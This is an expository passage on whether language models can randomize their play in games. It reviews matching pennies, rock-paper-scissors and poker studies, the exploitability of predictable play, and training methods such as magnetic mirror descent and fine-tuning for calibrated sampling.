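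An opponent's gain depends on the probability of each action given everything that opponent has seen. Hidden context therefore limits all three opponents. An opponent with a copy or the weights may very precisely measure the wrong distribution, and one who watches past moves may see a habit fade as the prompt changes. A developer can even use a bad habit, such as always picking the first action listed. If the program secretly shuffles two actions with a fair coin each round, both are equally likely from the opponent's point of view.

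But if the hidden instructions stay the same, an opponent can soon learn their effects from past moves. Some biases also survive rewording. Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, had two copies of GPT-4o mini play single rounds of rock-paper-scissors under seven differently worded prompts, with 100 games per prompt. Rock was the most common choice under every prompt, at 61 to 90 percent of choices. The highest share came from the prompt that told the model to choose randomly. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an opponent who always played Paper would have averaged between 0.47 and 0.86 points a round, without knowing which wording was in use.

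The model's choices changed more when the prompt included the history of play. With Scissors listed first, the model chose Rock 80 percent of the time in single rounds, but in a 100-round game it chose Paper 76 percent of the time and Rock only 19 percent. An opponent who had learned from single rounds to play Paper would have earned about 0.14 a round in the longer game, while one who played Scissors would have earned 0.57.

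### Right frequencies in a predictable order

In repeated play the opponent sees the agent's earlier moves, so the agent has to be unpredictable given those moves as well as on average. Suppose an agent plays heads half the time overall but switches from its previous move with probability s. An opponent who bets on a switch earns, on average, 2s − 1 times the stake each round. That is 0.6 of the stake at s = 0.8, and the whole stake if the agent always switches.

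An agent that switches moves half the time can still be predictable. For example, an agent that repeats the cycle heads, heads, tails, tails plays heads half the time and switches half the time, but its last two moves always determine the next one.

Longer patterns are harder to learn by watching. If the agent's next move depends on its last five, there are 32 possible histories, and an observer needs roughly 65 examples of each, or about 2,080 rounds, to detect a 60/40 tilt after every history. An opponent with a copy of the model and the prompt can instead put the actual history into the prompt before each move and query the model 65 times.

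Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found that some language models choose heads and tails with nearly perfect frequencies but make very predictable moves. They had four open-weight models play 50-round games of matching pennies, with a prompt that stated the 50/50 equilibrium and listed all earlier moves. They scored each pair by Nash distance, the straight-line distance between the players' observed frequencies and the equilibrium ones, which in this game runs from 0 to 1. In games between copies of the same model, with one-word answers at temperature 0.7, Llama-3-70B averaged 0.02, Qwen2.5-32B 0.00, Qwen2.5-72B 0.06 and the smaller Llama-3-8B 0.43. The three larger models came so close to equilibrium by alternating between heads and tails most of the time.

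At temperature zero, two copies of Llama-3-70B alternated in step, so the pennies matched in all 50 rounds and the matcher won 50 units, although the Nash distance was exactly zero. Two copies of Qwen2.5-72B did the same, and with Qwen2.5-32B the matcher won 42. The loser's prompt showed that it earned points by mismatching. If the winner had kept alternating, the loser could have started winning by repeating a move once and then alternating again.

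Sampling did not remove the problem. When the three larger models played one another at temperature 0.7, the average distance never exceeded 0.04, yet the player in the first seat finished up to 64 points ahead, equivalent to winning 41 of the 50 rounds. Two fair coins would typically finish about 14 points apart. These leads arose because the two players' habits happened to fit together, so they do not measure exploitability. A player who looked for the alternation could have done at least as well from either seat.

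The even frequencies may also be partly due to the game being familiar and the prompt stating its equilibrium. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated twelve games whose only equilibrium is mixed, named the actions Circle and Square, and left the equilibrium out of the prompt. None of the models played close to the equilibrium. In five of the twelve games, two copies of Llama-3-8B at temperature zero repeated the same pair of moves from the second round on, and one of them lost every remaining round.

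Vidler and Walsh saw move frequencies drift in longer games. In single rounds, GPT-4o mini played 77 percent Rock, 12 percent Paper and 11 percent Scissors. Over 100 rounds, with the full history in the prompt, its average shares were much closer to even, at 40, 43 and 17 percent. But in one 1,000-round game, the share of Rock rose from 77 percent in the first 100 rounds to 89 percent afterwards. The players tied about 80 percent of the rounds and won 92 and 104, whereas uniformly random play would have given each about 333 wins.

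Vidler and Walsh suggest that the models were trying to avoid losses, but the frequencies alone account for the ties. Two players who independently chose Rock 89 percent of the time and Paper 11 percent would tie in about 80 percent of rounds. This mix would also be a poor way to avoid losing, because an opponent who always played Paper would earn about 0.88 a round. In the two other 1,000-round games, Scissors became so rare that constant Paper would have earned 0.23 and 0.33 a round after the first 100 rounds. Those figures assume that the model would not have reacted to constant Paper.

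### Opponents that adapt

To find out whether a real opponent can make such gains, researchers need one that learns during the game. The psychology researchers Brockbank and Vul built several for rock-paper-scissors. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) describes one of these bots, which compares each of the player's moves with the one before. After Rock, for example, it counts how often the player chooses Rock again, moves up to Paper or drops to Scissors. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) calls these habits staying, upgrading and downgrading. The bot assumes that the player's most frequent habit will continue and plays the move that beats the predicted one. If the player chooses each move independently and with equal probability, the bot wins one round in three on average.

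In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) matched four models with 15 of these bots, playing 20 games of 300 rounds against each. Some bots followed a fixed pattern 90 percent of the time, and others tracked the model's own sequences and countered the predicted move. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 exploited the fixed patterns better than people did. Win rates were mostly lower against the adaptive bots.

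Wang and colleagues also fitted short programs to the recorded moves, and these predicted every model's next move substantially better than the equilibrium guess of one in three. Part of this predictability is a sign of good play, because a model that has found a bot's pattern should respond to it consistently, but an adaptive bot can exploit that consistency. The programs that best described the models forecast the opponent's next move without allowing for the opponent doing the same. A player who sticks to the equilibrium mixture wins a third of rounds against every bot, but trying to win more opens the player to exploitation. The string-writing method described earlier held ten pattern-seeking programs to roughly a draw, but the model never saw the history in that test, so it could not try to win more.

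### What poker results measure

Poker players have to randomize their play because a player who bets only with strong cards reveals them. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates equilibrium play. They adjusted the results for luck and measured them in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets, per hundred hands. Strong professionals typically win about 5. The best model, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 30.8. A program that picked its actions uniformly at random lost 284.9, over four times as much as one that folded at every chance.

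The language models mixed much less than GTO Wizard AI did. When an opponent opened with a bet, GPT-5.3 raised again only with the very best hands and called with nearly all the others it played, so an attentive opponent could infer a very strong hand from a raise. Provost and colleagues conclude that the models are "likely highly exploitable", but they infer this from charts of which hands the models played. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponent, so the results capture only moves that lose value even against an equilibrium player, and not sound actions chosen too often. A best-responding opponent would win at least as much as GTO Wizard AI did, so the loss of 16 is a minimum.

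Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, tried to measure mixing directly. Seven models played 1,000 hands at one table. They grouped each model's decisions by betting round and seat. For each group with at least ten decisions, they subtracted the share of the most common action from 1, then averaged the results to get the model's mixing score. They say equilibrium play usually scores between 0.35 and 0.55, and a score below 0.30 suggests nearly deterministic play.

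The groups don't account for the cards, however, so a player who always folds the weakest 60 percent of hands, calls with the next 25 percent and raises with the rest would score 0.40 without making any random choices. The score measures how varied the actions are and can't show whether the player chose them at random.

Mixing is one of nine skills that Singla and colleagues scored. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most, 15,730 dollars in chips, but came fifth on the average score across the nine skills. Grok 4 came first on that average and won 3,705 dollars. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.57, which is not statistically significant with seven models. Singla and colleagues did not calculate exploitability.

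The models kept notes on one another, and one hand shows how an opponent might exploit a player's habit. Claude had noted that one player tended to fold to large re-raises, so it re-raised that player with an ace and a queen. The player folded, though a third player had already gone all in, which may have been reason enough to fold.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that results against fixed opponents are a weak test because they can reward an agent that exploits those opponents' quirks while its own remain exploitable. The alternative is to compute the best response exactly, which is possible only in fairly small games. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of their generated games and had ten models play them against the equilibrium strategy. The five strongest models broke even, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal.

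The models in that test seldom randomized as the equilibrium does, and the strongest nearly always gave the same answer in the same situation. Yet a best response gained only about 0.06 chips a deal against the strongest models and 0.13 against the weakest. For comparison, the best and worst models in the main tournament differed by about three chips a game. The best-response calculation assumes a model's other moves follow the equilibrium, so it leaves out what an opponent could win from compounding errors.

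Private cards probably explain much of the small gain. If the agent in the hiding game received a secret card numbered 1 to 8 each round and hid Left whenever it drew the 1, it would be following a fixed rule, but the seeker would still face the equilibrium chance of 1/8 that it hid Left. A poker player can likewise bluff with certain weak hands every time, and the deal makes the bluffs unpredictable. Opponents could read GPT-5.3's raises because of the hands it chose to raise with, and a fixed rule that included some weak hands would have hidden its strong ones. Foster's game deals no cards, and an opponent who had learned the models' habits gained 16 to 56 percent of its equilibrium payoff when the models had no random number tool.

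## Can training make token sampling follow the equilibrium?

Developers might use reinforcement learning to train away the habits that opponents exploit. This training makes an answer more likely when that answer earns a high reward. But rewarding individual actions pushes a player toward a single action, even in games that require a mixture of actions.

### Why rewarding actions does not teach mixing

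Suppose an agent learns the hiding game against a seeker who looks Left with a fixed probability q. If the agent hides Left with probability p, its average loss is

7pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + p(8q − 1).

For a fixed q, the loss is linear in p, so it is smallest when the agent always hides Right or always hides Left. If the seeker looks Left 20 percent of the time, an agent that always hides Right loses 0.8 a round, while one that plays the equilibrium mixture loses 0.875. Training against this seeker therefore teaches the agent to always hide Right. A later seeker who knows this can look Right every time and win 1 a round.

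The line is flat only when the seeker looks Left one time in eight. Every value of p then gives the same average loss, 0.875, so the average reward does not favor 1/8. Chance outcomes in individual rounds still move p, and nothing returns it to 1/8.

A grader who knows the equilibrium can have the same effect. Suppose the grader draws a reference answer from the correct mixture and gives the agent a point for matching it. An agent that mixes correctly matches 78 percent of the time (1/8 × 1/8 + 7/8 × 7/8), while one that always answers Right matches 87.5 percent of the time.

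### Why self-play goes in circles

In self-play, a model trains against a copy of itself, so the opponent changes too. In matching pennies, let u be the matcher's probability of heads minus one half, and v the same for the opponent. The matcher earns 4uv on average. It gains by raising u when v is positive, and the opponent gains by lowering v when u is positive. Suppose each repeatedly shifts its probability by a tenth of the other's current lean:

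new u = u + 0.1v

new v = v − 0.1u

Each step increases u² + v², the squared distance from equilibrium, by 1 percent. If the matcher starts at 60 percent heads and the opponent at 50, they circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and drift outward. After about 330 steps, one of them plays a pure strategy. Smaller steps only slow the drift. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues note in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022) that learning of this kind diverges or cycles at any step size. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that play under a broad family of smoother learning rules keeps returning close to its starting point.

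Average play over time can still converge. In fictitious play, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces to a 1951 paper by Brown, each player best responds to the opponent's average play so far. In matching pennies, the matcher shows the side the opponent has shown more often, and the opponent shows the side the matcher has shown less often. Every choice is pure, and the runs of heads and tails grow longer, but each player's overall share of heads approaches one half.

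The mixture exists only in the record of past play, so a player has to store the mixture to use it. The player can keep every past version of itself and pick one at random before each game. It can also train a second network to imitate the average of past play, as in neural fictitious self-play, which *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) uses for comparison.

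Averaging is harder in games with several moves. The classical convergence proof covers games in which each player picks one complete plan. A program that averages each decision separately can lose the guarantee of convergence, because each past plan should be weighted by how often it leads to that decision. In the survey's simulation of Kuhn poker, a three-card game, fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.33 after 2,000 rounds.

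### A penalty for predictable play

Adding a bonus for randomness to the reward bends the straight line into a curve, which can have its best point at a mixture. Magnetic mirror descent, the method of Sokota and colleagues, pulls each player toward a reference strategy called the magnet, often an even split. It also limits how far a player moves in one step. With an even split as the magnet, the rule for matching pennies is

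new log-odds of heads = (old log-odds + η × payoff advantage of heads) / (1 + αη)

where η is the step size and α the strength of the pull. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of heads to tails, so they are zero for a fair coin, and the division shrinks them toward zero at every step. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.2, players close to the equilibrium halve their distance from it about every 47 steps. With α = 0 they spiral outward as before.

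In matching pennies, the method pulls the agent toward a fair coin, which happens to be the equilibrium. In general, the method converges to a quantal response equilibrium, the noisy equilibrium of McKelvey and Palfrey. In the hiding game, the agent would settle at playing Left 10.4 percent of the time with a pull of 0.1, 8.5 percent with a pull of 1, and 41.4 percent with a pull of 10. A seeker who knew these frequencies would win an average of 0.896, 0.915 and 2.90 a round, respectively, compared with 0.875 at the true equilibrium.

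The usual remedy is to weaken the pull gradually during training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that this can match counterfactual regret minimization in small games. That method, which underlies many poker solvers, tracks how much better each action would have done and shifts play toward the better ones. However, *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that magnetic mirror descent has no known convergence proof when the pull weakens or the magnet moves.

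Experiments support the simpler methods. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, did more than 7,000 training runs and computed exact exploitability in five large games. Deep-learning methods built on fictitious play or regret minimization did not outperform ordinary reinforcement learning methods, which adjust a policy directly from its rewards. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a four-player card game, the model's play became steadily less random without the randomness bonus, and a moderate bonus improved its results.

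### Poker and Stratego programs

Some game-playing programs choose actions by drawing at random from a mixture that training or calculation was designed to find. Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, learned six-player no-limit hold'em by self-play with a form of counterfactual regret minimization. During play, it worked out a strategy for every hand it might hold, so that its bets would not reveal its cards, and then drew an action at random from the probabilities for its actual hand. DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 program for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces, drew its moves from the softmax output of a neural network. Its training method added a penalty for straying from a reference strategy, found the equilibrium of the penalized game, made that the new reference, and repeated these steps.

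The evidence that Pluribus and DeepNash came close to equilibrium is indirect. Pluribus won about 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands over 10,000 hands of poker against tables of five professionals. DeepNash won 84 percent of its ranked Stratego games on the online platform Gravon and reached third place in the platform's all-time rankings. These results show that strong human players did not find a weakness, but a best-responding opponent might have found one. Stratego is too large for anyone to compute that opponent exactly. In games with more than two players, such as the six-player poker Pluribus played, even an exact equilibrium strategy can lose when the other players depart from theirs.

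Smaller games allow a direct test of how close a strategy is to equilibrium. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta computed the best response to their program for two-player limit hold'em, and that response won less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) also used games small enough to check by exact calculation whether its strategies approximated equilibrium.

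### Language models trained on poker

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B in two stages. It first imitated about 5,000 decisions from a solver, each with a written explanation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded each action according to the solver's regret, a measure of how much better that action would have done than the solver's usual play. For comparison, they replaced the second stage with self-play that rewarded only the result of the game. The table shows the chips each version won or lost against the solver over 100 games of Kuhn poker and of Leduc hold'em, a small game with two betting rounds:

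| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Kuhn poker | Leduc hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −36 | −68.5 |
| Regret rewards only | −5 | −55 |
| Imitation, then self-play for results | −14 | −103.5 |
| Imitation, then regret rewards | −2 | −34 |

Self-play after imitation made the model worse at Leduc than it had been with no training. The full two-stage method did best but still lost in both games. A judge model also rated the players' reasoning from 0 to 2, giving the trained model 1.93 for using game theory instead of rules of thumb but only 1.06 for getting facts right, such as how strong a hand was. The differences in Kuhn poker are small. Each hand is worth one or two chips, so luck could move a 100-hand total by 10 chips or more, although replaying every deal with the seats swapped removes some of that luck.

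The regret rewards have the same flaw as the grader in the hiding game. At any decision point, the solver gives each action a fixed score, so always choosing the highest-scoring action earns the highest average reward. A penalty for moving away from a reference model can preserve some randomness, but the rewards don't train the model toward the right proportions. As with the GTO Wizard results, counting chips won against a solver would not reveal the problem.

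Dai and colleagues then taught the model to call the solver as a tool. The model lost only 3 chips to the solver at Leduc, and 5 to a neural-network version of the solver at limit hold'em. The solver was now choosing the actions, and Dai and colleagues attribute the remaining losses to occasional mistakes in calling it.

In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) penalized exploitability during training, estimating it as the average advantage that a fixed set of adversaries gained over the model. In Kuhn poker, Gemma 4 E4B's estimated exploitability started at 0.211 and fell to zero after the model imitated expert strategies, before any reinforcement learning. Qwen 3.5-4B's started at 0.705 and reached zero partway through training, but finished at 0.847. A model can score zero without playing the equilibrium if the adversaries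 miss its weakness. In the hiding game, an agent that always hides Right loses nothing to adversaries who always look Left, but a seeker who looks Right beats it every round.

Other self-play work on language models has different aims. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game to improve general reasoning, and reported gains of up to 10 percent across eight reasoning benchmarks.

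### Explaining a solver's mixture in words

In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) put lessons from a solver in the prompt instead of training the language models. They argue that human poker writing is a poor source for learning to mix, because it mostly explains single memorable decisions. In a pilot, they fine-tuned a Qwen model on posts from a poker forum, and it learned the vocabulary and local rules of thumb but not the logic of balancing a whole range of hands.

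Their method condenses more than 250 million solver decisions into a small decision tree. Each leaf of the tree corresponds to one action, and the chance of reaching it depends on a few quantities, such as the strength of a draw. For a new hand, the method finds another hand in the same public situation that the solver plays differently, then writes a rule about how the two hands differ. The language model takes the rule as input and outputs the probabilities it would use for the new hand.

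With the rules, the average gap between the models' stated probabilities and the solver's fell from 21.1 to 10.0 percentage points per action across eight model configurations. The models named the solver's most likely action 76.1 percent of the time, up from 57.2 percent. Giving them the solver's raw summary numbers without a rule increased the gap to 25.6 points. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, the rules reduced the gap from 17.4 to 10.5 points.

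In one example, the models leaned toward folding a ten and a nine that could still make a straight, while the solver never folded the hand and mixed calls with raises. The rule contrasted this hand with a weaker one that the solver did fold, and GPT-5.5 moved toward the solver's mixture.

The rules rely on solver calculations for the specific hand, so the models still need a solver. The models also only stated their probabilities, so an agent would need a program to make the draw or would have to sample accurately itself.

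### Fine-tuning for accurate sampling

Sampling accuracy responds to training when the objective rewards the right proportions. The standard way to train a model on example answers penalizes it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each one. If one example in eight is Left, the average penalty is

−(1/8) ln p − (7/8) ln(1 − p)

which is smallest at exactly p = 1/8. Always answering Right would make the penalty infinite, because sooner or later an example would say Left.

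Baldelli and colleagues, who had called the string-writing method brittle, trained their twelve open-weight models with this objective. The models practiced drawing single random numbers from 24 kinds of distribution and were tested on 12 other kinds, including weighted coins and six-way choices with stated probabilities. One version of the training used sampled answers, and the other used the correct probability for each next token. Both reduced the typical error by a factor of two to four.

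The training substantially reduced arithmetic skill and lowered GPT-OSS-20B's general benchmark score from 0.463 to between 0.33 and 0.39, depending on the version. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on short answers without reasoning discouraged the models from reasoning at length.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found a way to use reinforcement learning. They sample 64 replies to the same prompt and compare the group with the target. Giving the whole group one score teaches nothing in the standard algorithm, which subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and so leaves zero. They instead reward each reply separately:

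reward = 2 × (target share of its answer − share of that answer among the other replies)

Suppose 16 of 64 replies in the hiding game say Left, twice the equilibrium share. Each Left reply gets a reward of 2 × (0.125 − 15/63), or about −0.23, and each Right reply gets about +0.26. Training makes Left rarer until its share matches the equilibrium and the rewards are close to zero. Unlike the payoff against a fixed opponent, this reward depends on how often the model already takes the action.

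They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, for about one hour on one graphics processor. Before training, it gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent when asked for a coin with a 0.5 percent chance of heads. Afterwards it gave 4.1 percent. The table shows how far the model's answers were from the target, using total variation distance minus the distance that chance alone would produce:

| Targets | Before training | After training |
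|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 0.477 | 0.101 |
| Same kinds of distribution, new settings | 0.483 | 0.161 |
| New kinds of distribution | 0.589 | 0.376 |

The first two rows leave out one kind of distribution with many rare outcomes. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following barely changed. Directly training the model to give every outcome its stated probability, on the same targets, matched them more closely but lowered the general knowledge score by 10 points and the instruction-following score by 23.

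### New games, prompts and temperatures

An agent facing an unfamiliar game has to find the right probabilities before it can sample from them. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to state equilibrium mixtures for random zero-sum games with two or three actions per player. They trained one version on a solver's answers and another with a reward based on the exploitability of the mixture it wrote down. This reward avoids the straight-line problem because it scores the whole mixture, so in the hiding game only a stated 1/8 would earn the top score.

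A stated pair of mixtures passed if its exploitability was below a tenth of the maximum possible. The table gives the percentage of games passed, using the first answer from each trained model and the best of four from the untrained one:

| Player | 2 actions | 3 actions | 5 actions | 7 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, best of four | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Trained on solver answers | 100 | 84 | 33 | 12 |
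| Trained with exploitability reward | 77 | 50 | 21 | 7 |
| Safest single action, no mixing | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |

The skill carried over only weakly to larger games. At five and seven actions, the better of the two trained models did barely better than a player who always picks the action with the best worst case. That player also passed most of the small games, partly because about two thirds of random two-action games have an equilibrium without randomization. At twelve actions, both trained models failed almost completely. Reordering the actions or rescaling the payoffs changed their scores little, which suggests they had learned more than a preference for certain positions.

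Sampling skill carries over better between prompts. When Baldelli and colleagues reworded their requests in four ways, the trained models' worst result beat the untrained models' best. Results were mixed when they asked the models to write multiple-choice questions with correct answers spread evenly over four positions. GPT-OSS-20B's distance from an even spread fell from 0.166 to about 0.07, while Llama-3.2-3B's rose from 0.066 to about 0.19. Arabi and colleagues also trained their small model on draws from urns and on opinion surveys. Its error then fell by 61 to 72 percent on an unseen task about book preferences, and by 56 to 69 percent on prompts that left out the probabilities, so that the model had to infer them from the context.

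Its remaining error on new urn and survey prompts was 0.03 to 0.04. In the hiding game, an error of 0.04 could mean hiding Left 16.5 percent of the time and losing 1.16 a round, which is more than an agent loses by always hiding Right. So even a well-trained sampler may be too imprecise for a lopsided game.

Both sampling studies trained and tested their models at temperature 1. A one-word agent that learned to hide Left 12.5 percent of the time at that setting would do so 5.8 percent of the time at temperature 0.7. Baldelli and colleagues also switched reasoning off during training, so their results do not show that the skill survives in a model that reasons before it acts. When the distribution is written out and the draws must be exact, they recommend an ordinary random number generator, which takes less compute and is more accurate. They consider fine-tuning more useful when the valid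 answers are too numerous or too vague to list.
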